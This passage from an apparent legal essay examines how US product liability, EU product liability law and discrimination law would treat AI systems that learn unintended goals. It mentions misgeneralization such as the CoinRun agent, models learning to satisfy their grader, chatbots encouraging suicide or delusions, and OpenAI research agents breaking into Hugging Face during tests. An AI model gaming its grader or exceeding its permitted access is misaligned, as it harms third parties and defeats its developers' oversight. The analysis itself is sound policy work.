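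A higher court is unlikely to rule on *Garcia* itself. An attempt at an early appeal failed in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

Other courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025, and a California trial court that refused in 2023 to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court in that case would not extend product liability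 to social media.

The 2026 chatbot cases have not settled the question. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, but Courthouse News reports that the dispute was about an overlapping state case. OpenAI has since argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product in three Florida suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

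### Three kinds of defect

If a model is a product, the claimant must still show that it was defective. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) divides defects into three kinds.

| Kind of defect | When a product has it | What the maker must have been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | Nothing |
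| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | The risk of harm |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | The risk of harm |

Only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability. Hylton calls failure to warn a form of negligence, and Ramakrishnan describes the Restatement's approach to design defects in much the same way.

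### Did the model depart from its intended design?

If a developer wants an agent that collects coins but gets one that runs to the right, the product is not what the developer intended. A claimant could argue that this is a manufacturing defect, which would allow recovery without proof of carelessness. Language in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) supports this argument. The California Supreme Court said that a product with a manufacturing defect differs from "the manufacturer's intended result" or from other supposedly identical units.

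A flaw shared by every copy of a trained model could still be a manufacturing defect, even though such defects typically affect individual units, like a crack in one bottle. The Restatement compares a product with its intended design. If a factory misreads a drawing and fits the wrong bolt to every car, every car departs from its design.

More seriously, the argument confuses a design with a purpose. If a car rolls over on a sharp bend because it is too tall, and the factory built it exactly to the drawings, it has a design defect, even though nobody intended it to roll over. If failing to achieve the maker's purpose were enough to establish a manufacturing defect, nearly every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect, and claimants would not need to show that a safer design was available.

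It is harder to say what corresponds to the drawings for a trained model. Ramakrishnan points out that engineers find a model's weights through training rather than designing them. Engineers do choose the training data, the scoring rule and the instructions, but an agent can learn to run to the right even when all of these are as planned. If the engineers had specified that 2% of the training levels should place the coin randomly, and a bug left those levels out, the finished agent would depart from its intended design even though every copy was the same. Most misgeneralization involves no such bug, so courts will probably treat it as a question of design.

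Hylton argues that strict liability suits manufacturing defects because they are so rare that consumers don't look for them. Liability then helps the market identify producers with poor processes. This reasoning would also apply to some learned proxies, since buyers can't easily see them either. The comparison is weaker if most trained systems have learned proxies, because buyers then have more reason to ask about them.

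If a court did accept the manufacturing argument, developers would have the same reason to test before release as under any other form of strict liability. But the rule could discourage them from writing detailed specifications, because a record of exactly how a model should behave would give claimants a standard to measure it against.

### Would another design have been safer?

To prove a design defect under the Restatement, a claimant must normally identify a reasonable alternative design. For a learned proxy, this might be a different prediction target or more varied training. California's standard jury instruction on weighing risks against benefits is easier for claimants. They must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that never investigated the risks would have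 little evidence for this.

As in negligence, the result can depend on what the court assumes the developer knew. In the earlier example, retraining was worth its $8m cost only to a developer that knew its model had learned the harmful proxy, so only that developer's design would be defective.

The Restatement's commentary charges a seller with knowledge of whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Since a $1m test would have found the proxy, ignorance does not help a developer that skipped the test. Some courts have gone further. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine* (1974), the Oregon Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would have sold the product had it known of the danger, even if the actual manufacturer could not have known. This approach resembles the "unconditional" version of negligence in the economic models, and is similarly harsh on a developer whose system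 had a flaw that no affordable test could have found.

Ramakrishnan thinks the question of alternative designs will often confuse juries, because a claimant's real complaint may be that the developer tested too little and released a model with a hidden tendency. Catherine Sharkey, an academic supporter of product liability for AI, replies that choices about training data and testing can support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but argues that jurors will focus on the finished product and give too little weight to how the developer trained and tested it.

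The lack of a better design could also weaken a negligence claim in the same lawsuit. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find both that a car's design had no defect and that the company had designed it negligently. A jury that sees no better design for a model might therefore reject both claims, even if a careful developer would have discovered the fault and not released the model. A developer that failed to test its model would then escape liability it probably deserved.

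The lack of a known safer alternative is a particular problem for plaintiffs when a model has learned to satisfy its grader. Without such an alternative, courts rarely find a product defective unless it has very little social value, and most general-purpose models are plainly useful.

In some states a claimant can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits a case where a chatbot encourages its own user's suicide, but it is less suitable when the victim isn't the customer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which people injured by a fertiliser bomb sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. They lost partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Patients passed over because of a risk score could face a similar problem if the court looked only at what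 hospitals expected of the software.

Hylton objects to the consumer-expectations test for a different reason. Complex products always carry some risks that buyers cannot see, so the test makes manufacturers provide an expensive form of insurance. He therefore prefers weighing risks against benefits. For learned proxies, much depends on whether the risk was hidden only from the buyer or from the developer as well. If the developer could have found the risk cheaply, having to pay for the harm gives it a good reason to look.

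### Beshada, Feldman and what a maker could have known

Failure-to-warn cases most directly raise the question of whether liability depends on what a company knew, because a company cannot warn of a danger it doesn't know about. The New Jersey Supreme Court gave different answers to that question two years apart.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers wanted to argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The court rejected the defence and in effect treated them as having known what scientists discovered later. It reasoned that manufacturers would invest more in safety research if they had to pay for hazards they failed to discover. It also thought juries would struggle to decide what science could have revealed decades earlier.

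*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. This time the court asked what the manufacturer knew or should have known when it sold the drug, and it confined *Beshada* to its own facts. But it required the manufacturer to prove that information about the risk had not been reasonably available.

*Beshada* and *Feldman* lead to the same result for a learned proxy whenever a reasonable test would have found the fault. If no such test existed, the developer owes nothing under *Feldman* but still pays under *Beshada*, so *Beshada* gives it the same reason to invent a test as strict liability does.

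Most American courts now ask what risks were knowable at the time of sale. Massachusetts judged products in hindsight until *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about breast implants. Its highest court held that manufacturers must warn only of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing before sale could have revealed.

Courts also hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case under Texas law, the court explained that a manufacturer must therefore keep up with scientific research and test its products, and that more dangerous products require more testing. A start-up could not defend itself by saying that none of its engineers had read about goal misgeneralization. It might still argue that the published methods would not have worked on its model.

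The expert standard formally treats a developer that did not test its system no better than one that tested, found the fault and stayed silent. In practice, the developer that did not test may do better where the claimant has to prove what a test would have shown. *Feldman* removes much of that advantage by putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A developer that has tested can also give a specific warning, such as "this score predicts spending and understates illness in patients with poor access to care", while one that has not can only warn that AI makes mistakes, which a court may well find inadequate.

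The Restatement's commentary generally requires a reasonable safer design instead of a warning when the warning would leave a significant risk. Telling hospitals that the software predicted cost would not have helped patients if the hospitals kept using its scores, and a better prediction target was available.

### Learning about the fault after sale

Many states require a seller to warn about dangers it discovers after sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement, the duty arises when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of a warning, and the seller can identify the people to warn and reach them effectively. Section 11 does not require a seller to recall a product unless a regulator orders it to, but a seller that begins a recall voluntarily can be liable for carrying it out carelessly.

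The duty to warn after a sale gives a firm its clearest reason under product liability law not to look for new risks. Under the Restatement's commentary, the duty usually arises when new information comes to the seller's attention, and constantly monitoring products in use is generally too burdensome to require. A developer that keeps testing a released model may therefore acquire a duty to warn that a competitor that tests less never has. Past victims may also learn from the warning whom to sue. But the commentary does require a seller to investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk, especially a serious one, so a developer can't safely ignore complaints.

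The reason for excusing sellers from monitoring is much weaker for AI. The maker of a lawnmower cannot track it after sale, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can record what the model does, contact its customers and change the model for everyone at once. A court could reasonably expect more monitoring from such a company. It might also treat each updated version as a new sale, and the developer would then have to meet the full standard again, judged in light of everything it had learned since the previous version.

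A developer that has published a model's weights may not know who is using the model and can't force anyone to install a corrected version. The conditions in section 10 would then be much harder to satisfy.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Section 3 of the Restatement lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. If a new car's steering locks on an empty road, the driver doesn't have to identify which part failed or describe a better one. This rule is called the malfunction doctrine, and Ramakrishnan would extend it to negligence.

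Section 3 could be very useful to someone injured by a system pursuing a learned goal, because they would not have to prove what the goal was or how the system learned it. It works best when a product plainly fails to do its job. If a household robot meant to clean a kitchen repeatedly pushes over a person standing in its way, a jury could probably infer a defect whether the cause was misgeneralization or a broken sensor. Inferring a defect from one patient's unremarkable risk score would be much harder.

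A developer gains little under this rule by not testing its system, because its ignorance doesn't prevent the inference. A developer with good test records has a better chance of showing that something else, such as a user's changes to the software, caused the accident. But records of the same behaviour before release would considerably strengthen the claimant's case.

### What product liability leaves out

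Product liability covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that keeps a model private and uses it as a sales agent on message boards. The agent encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother could sue the developer for negligence, but not under product liability, because the developer never distributed the model. The same problem arises if someone steals an unreleased model, or misuses it after the developer has given it to an outside organisation for testing.

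It is unclear whether product liability law covers models with published weights. A company that gives a model away to promote its other products is arguably distributing it commercially, so the law could apply. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly would not apply to a release without a commercial motive. Courts could extend the law to such releases, but because the ordinary rule makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable, a hobbyist who put a defective free model into an app might then owe as much as the company that trained it.

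Even when a company has sold the model, product liability generally doesn't cover purely economic loss. Section 21 of the Restatement covers financial losses that follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's other property. If an AI bookkeeper learned to make accounts look balanced and a client lost money as a result, the client would usually have to bring a contract claim or another kind of claim.

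These limits exclude most or all of the harm from the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had received no product, but that alone would not defeat its claim because bystanders can sue. The stronger objections are that OpenAI was using the agents in its own tests and that most of the loss was financial. If a customer's agent had done the same thing using a model OpenAI sold, only the objection about financial loss would clearly remain.

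The hospital algorithm is a much better candidate. The vendor sold it commercially, and a patient whose illness worsened suffered a physical injury. The patient could not easily allege a manufacturing defect, because the software predicted cost as its makers had planned. But Obermeyer and colleagues had tested other prediction targets, which would help prove that a safer design existed. Under California's jury instruction, the vendor would then have to justify its choice. The patient would still have to prove that the score contributed to the injury, which is as difficult here as in a negligence claim.

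The vendor's lack of testing would probably not protect it, because an expert manufacturer could have found the fault before Obermeyer and colleagues did. If the vendor had made the comparison and kept selling the software unchanged, a jury might also award punitive damages. If it had changed the target instead, it would have avoided the harm from later sales, but might still have to warn hospitals using the old version.

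### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It defines AI systems to include software that pursues "human- or machine-defined objectives", according to the sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee). A developer could not avoid that definition by saying the system had found its own goal.

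PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict contracts that unfairly limit liability. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A hospital that used the cost-predicting software as supplied might therefore not be liable under those provisions.

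Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* says the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The law firm thinks this raises questions of fairness and due process. This retroactive reach would also increase the legal risk that old test results pose to the companies that hold them, but would not improve decisions those companies have already made.

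The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Hawley has since introduced another bill, with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, that is closer to the facts of the break-in. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

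## How does the European Union's new product liability law treat behaviour that a system learned?

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) classifies software as a product and requires its maker to compensate people hurt by a defect, even if the maker was careful. The Directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A model released by that date stays under the old law unless the company later changes it substantially.

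Governments must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a court in a late country must interpret its existing law to fit the directive as far as the wording allows.

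### Learning before and after release

*Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to software whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's computers. Its recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding by themselves, name AI systems as an example of software and treat their developers as manufacturers. They also exclude information from what counts as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's words or a patient's risk score are also only information, but the recitals accept that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a score comes from running a program.

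A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The claimant doesn't have to show, as American law often requires, that the product departed from its intended design or that a better design existed. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the right isn't defective unless that behaviour endangers somebody. A warning doesn't cure a defect, so a vendor could not escape liability by listing every way its system might go wrong.

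Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The passage is about learning after release, while most misgeneralization, which the quoted words seem to describe exactly, happens before release. The CoinRun agent, for example, had finished learning when the researchers moved the coin. A court would treat a goal like that as one of the product's ordinary characteristics, which courts have to consider anyway.

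A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. If the system learned its goal in training, that defence fails because the defect was there from the start, even if it only became apparent years later. If the system learned the goal after release, the defence still fails if the defect is in software that the manufacturer still controls.

### Control after release

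A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Most companies that run models on their own computers will therefore be in control until they withdraw the model. During that time they are liable for defects caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. According to the recitals, the Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, so a developer may decide not to retrain a faulty model, but it has to pay for the harm that follows.

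Under the EU law, a manufacturer's liability for a missing update doesn't depend on what it had heard about the problem, whereas an American seller's duty to warn after a sale does. Manufacturers therefore have much less reason to avoid monitoring their products.

Under the recitals, a system that changes substantially through an update or its own continued learning counts as a new product from that moment. A system can also become a new product when another company modifies it. For example, a hospital group that retrained a vendor's model outside the vendor's control and then put it to use could become a manufacturer, and would be liable for everything except the parts its changes did not affect.

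It is less clear how the Directive applies to published model weights. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it does cover a model that a company gives away as part of its business. When a business builds a hobbyist's free model into a product, the business is liable for the model's defects and the hobbyist is not. This avoids the problem in American law of a hobbyist owing as much as the company that trained the model.

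### Making the developer hand over its records

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. This is a large change in countries where parties to a lawsuit rarely see each other's files. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

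Five presumptions then help the claimant. The developer may rebut any of them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Example involving a learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | It withholds its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | It lacks logging that the law requires |
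| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | A cleaning robot pushes somebody over |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Other patients with wrongly low scores got worse in the same way |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Proof would require explaining how a neural network works |

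The last presumption probably matters most for learned goals. The recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult, and the claimant doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. How much the presumption helps depends on each country's usual standard of proof. It makes a real difference where judges usually demand a high degree of probability, because the claimant only has to show that something is "likely". It may add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier wording for "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on national variations.

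Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two older Court of Justice rulings that support the same conclusion. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the court held that a pacemaker could be defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the one in the patient was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, it let national courts infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The first ruling should make repeat claims over a trained model cheaper, because every copy has the same weights and proof of what one copy learned applies to them all.

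The duty to disclose, though, covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The recitals extend it to new documents, but only those the developer can make by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court cannot readily use this duty to order a developer to run a test it skipped. The presumption of defect that applies when a developer hides test results is therefore little help against one that has no results because it never tested. National bills also differ on how far courts' powers go. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that Denmark's bill expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, while Finland's lets courts decide only how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for disobedience.

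A developer that did not test its system still has less evidence to rebut a presumption, and it may be breaking a safety rule. The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI safety, will require testing and logging for systems it classes as high-risk, and a breach could establish a presumption of defect. This would work much like a duty to test. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the EU has delayed a core part of the AI Act.

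### What counts as undiscoverable

The developer's best argument will often be the development risk defence. A developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not be expected to have discovered the defect, and the European Commission complained that this amounted to a negligence test. The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would read the statute that way. But it made clear that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the producer knew or what its industry usually did.

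The court's one limit was that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese, in a journal that never leaves the region. A European producer could not fairly be expected to know of that work. Most published AI research goes online in English, so very little of it is inaccessible in this sense. A start-up would have no defence if its engineers had never heard of goal misgeneralization, or if it had decided not to look for research on it.

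The more serious gap concerns knowledge that AI companies keep secret. Suppose a developer invents a test that reveals a new kind of harmful goal but doesn't publish the test. Its competitors can say that the test was not accessible to them. The developer might try to claim the defence too, because the recitals refer to accessible knowledge "and not to the actual knowledge" of the company. I doubt a court would accept this, since a company that has discovered a defect can hardly prove that the defect was undiscoverable. But publishing the test would end the defence for the whole industry, including for the developer's own later models, so the defence gives companies some reason to keep such tests secret.

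The new Directive also changes the date at which knowledge counts for the defence that a fault was undiscoverable. Under the old law, that date was the moment of release. The new text refers to that moment "or" the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. Read with the recital, the defence would end once scientific knowledge made the fault discoverable. If somebody published a reliable test in 2028, a developer still running a model from 2027 could no longer use the defence for a fault the test would reveal. A developer will argue that "or" lets it choose the release date, but that reading would make the added words almost pointless.

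### Is misgeneralization a known risk?

A developer may know that trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal and still be unable to tell whether its own model has. An English court considered the same problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags, and routine screening in Britain began only in September 1991. Mr Justice Burton held that the development risks defence protects producers only against unknown risks. Once a risk is known, a producer that continues to supply the product is liable for the harm, even if it cannot tell which individual items are defective.

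On that reasoning, the defence would rarely excuse misgeneralization, which developers have known about since at least 2021. A model with a 10% chance of having learned a harmful proxy is like a bag with a 10% chance of carrying the virus. The developer cannot tell whether the model has learned the proxy, but can estimate the risk, raise the model's price, buy insurance or decide not to release it.

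The counter-argument is also strong. Hepatitis C was one disease with one known effect, whereas "the wrong goal" could be almost anything. Engineers have always known that programs contain bugs, so if general knowledge of a risk ruled out the defence, it would never apply to software, and the legislature could have said so. The comparison with blood is also weak because only a few bags were infected, whereas every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, which makes it look like a design defect. In a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the defence does not cover manufacturing defects, but left room for it to cover design defects. The Amsterdam District Court had also departed from Burton's approach before he ruled. In 1999 it accepted the defence for blood that had passed on HIV, because the donor's infection was too recent for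 any test to detect, although such infections were known to occur.

The Directive's wording slightly favours the developer, because the test is whether "the defectiveness" could be discovered, not whether anybody knew of the general danger. The recital about unexpected behaviour favours the claimant. Burton's judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU, and later English judges have criticised other parts of it.

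I think courts should draw the line at risks specific enough to estimate. Researchers have described how a model comes to satisfy its grader, and Højmark and colleagues have measured it, so a developer can roughly estimate that risk even if it cannot rule it out in a particular model. A developer cannot estimate the risk of a kind of failure nobody has described. Drawing the line here would keep a small defence while still making developers pay for harm caused by the learned goals people already worry about.

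For many learned goals, the argument is unnecessary because somebody could have found the fault. Moving the coin, for example, required no scientific advance. The defence concerns what could be discovered with existing knowledge, so a test that needed only ordinary tools probably counts as available even if nobody thought to run it.

Countries may reject the defence altogether if their law already did, provided they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland is keeping its exclusion. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries whose laws or bills retain the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions, such as Germany's for genetic engineering. A country that wants to drop the defence from now on can do so only for specific categories of product, on public interest grounds, and normally after waiting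 six months for the Commission's opinion. AI systems could be such a category. At present, a person injured in Sweden by a system with an undiscoverable learned goal may have to contest the defence, while someone injured by the same model in Finland does not.

### Applying the Directive to the two cases

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss do not create liability on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it causes purely economic loss.

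Suppose a European hospital bought the cost-predicting software after the new Directive took effect. A Black patient who was passed over but stayed well would have no claim under it and would have to turn to discrimination law. A patient whose diabetes got worse would be in a much better position than under negligence. Under the Directive, courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. Software meant to find patients before they deteriorate is arguably similar, though the vendor could say its purpose is to allocate places in a programme. The development risk defence would fail, because in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published both the fault and the method for finding it.

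Causation would still be the hardest part for the patient to prove, although he could rely on the presumptions. The vendor could not reduce its liability by blaming doctors who failed to enrol him, because the Directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's omission. He would also have only three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, so a patient who never learns that a score existed could lose his claim.

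The Directive would not help Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company, its systems and data were for professional use, and its loss was mainly financial. Individual customers whose information the agents saw would also have difficulty claiming, since the recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it. The break-in also happened too early for the Directive to apply. The Directive does remove one obstacle present in American law, because it covers a company that develops a product for its own use if the company first uses it commercially in the EU. That rule probably would not cover an internal test on American computers.

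### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for the harms that product liability leaves out. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but made fault easier to prove. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on it to claim for any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination.

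It had two main parts. The first would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, even before a lawsuit began, if the injured person had already asked and been refused. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Under the second part, the court would have presumed that a defendant's breach caused the system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the output had caused the damage, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.

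Many claims about missing tests fail at that link. The earlier claimant, who could show only a 48% chance that a test would have prevented her injury, loses under the ordinary standard, but 48% might well count as "reasonably likely". For systems outside the high-risk class, the proposal's presumption applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult, and its disclosure rules didn't apply. The hospital algorithm would probably have been in the high-risk class. OpenAI's research agents probably would not, so Hugging Face might have had help with proving causation but not with obtaining records.

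The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The break-in revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a gap when large companies run experiments that harm people or businesses. He named Kim van Sparrentak (Green), Brando Benifei (Socialist) and Axel Voss (centre-right).

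Stanciuc reports that in a parliamentary debate in late October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act's AI Office has been able to demand information and impose fines since August 2026, but the Act is a weak substitute for compensation because a fine doesn't repay the victim. The liability act van Sparrentak asked for fits the Hugging Face case better than the 2022 proposal did, because that harm came from a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

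### When testing pays under the Directive

In the running example, testing before release is worthwhile if the developer expects to pay for more than 36% of the harm a proxy would cause. For the kinds of damage the Directive covers, its presumptions make liability above that threshold much more likely, and the developer gains nothing by claiming ignorance. This gives the developer a strong reason to test, probably stronger than the one American product liability provides for the same fault.

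The developer's incentive to test is much weaker once half the harm has happened, because disclosure would give claimants the new test results. If those results would give every past victim the proof they lack, testing costs the developer $4.3m on average, as before. Leaving the model alone costs it whatever share of the $5m expected harm it would have to pay for anyway, so testing is cheaper only if that share is above 86%. The presumptions would have to be very effective for the share to be that high.

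European law makes finding a fault less risky for a developer in one respect. The Directive provides for compensation, not punishment, and European courts seldom award punitive damages, so a developer that finds a fault and hesitates does not risk the enormous award an American jury might make. The lower risk also gives the developer less reason to tell the victims what it found.

A developer's incentive to invent tests for faults that no existing test can reveal depends on whether courts follow Burton. If they do, inventing a test saves the developer money, just as under strict liability. If they accept the defence, the developer owes nothing until somebody invents a test, so it is better off leaving that research to others.

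## How does discrimination law hold someone responsible for an effect no one intended?

A patient who was passed over by the hospital algorithm but stayed well has no injury to sue over in negligence or product liability. But under discrimination law, losing a fair chance at the extra-help programme can itself be a wrong, and the patient may not have to show that anyone intended it.

### From Duke Power's diploma rule to the 1991 Act

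The American rule comes from a dispute at a power station in North Carolina. Duke Power had openly kept its Black workers in the lowest-paid department. In 1965, as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made that illegal, the company began to require a high school diploma to transfer out of that department, and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for new hires to the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing the work satisfactorily.

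In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found that it did not adopt its job requirements in order to discriminate. The Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". If the company wanted capable workers, the diploma it required was a poor proxy for ability.

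In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win by requiring workers to prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas group had alleged that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court warned that a statistical disparity is not enough, and that a claimant must show that a particular policy caused the disparity.

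Liability for disparate impact rests on statutes, because the Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call even the statutory foundations "rickety". The civil rights laws clearly prohibited intentional discrimination, but the status of disparate impact under them was always somewhat uncertain, and the Supreme Court has grown more hostile to such claims over the past 25 years.

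### A screen that passes 60% of men and 42% of women

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a company's screening software passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The pass rates are 60% and 42%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (80%) as evidence of disparate impact. The ratio would have reached four-fifths if 30 more women had passed.

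The four-fifths rule is only a guideline because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. If six of ten men and four of ten women had passed, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but a gap of two people could easily be luck. So courts also consider the likelihood that chance produced the gap. With 500 applicants of each sex, a gap of 18 percentage points is about 5.7 standard deviations. The Supreme Court has said that chance becomes a doubtful explanation at two or three standard deviations.

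The claimant must also identify the practice that caused the disparity. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, argues that this is unrealistic for a system with a hundred inputs, because the disparity may come from how they interact. The 1991 Act helps a little by letting a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A trained model seems to fit that description well.

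Swisher proposes measuring how much a system's output reveals about a protected trait, a quantity called mutual information, instead of searching for the input that caused the discrimination. The law would presume discrimination above a set threshold. But in this example, someone who knew only whether an applicant had passed could guess the applicant's sex correctly just 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is about 0.02 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the threshold would have to be very low to catch a screen that clearly fails the four-fifths test.

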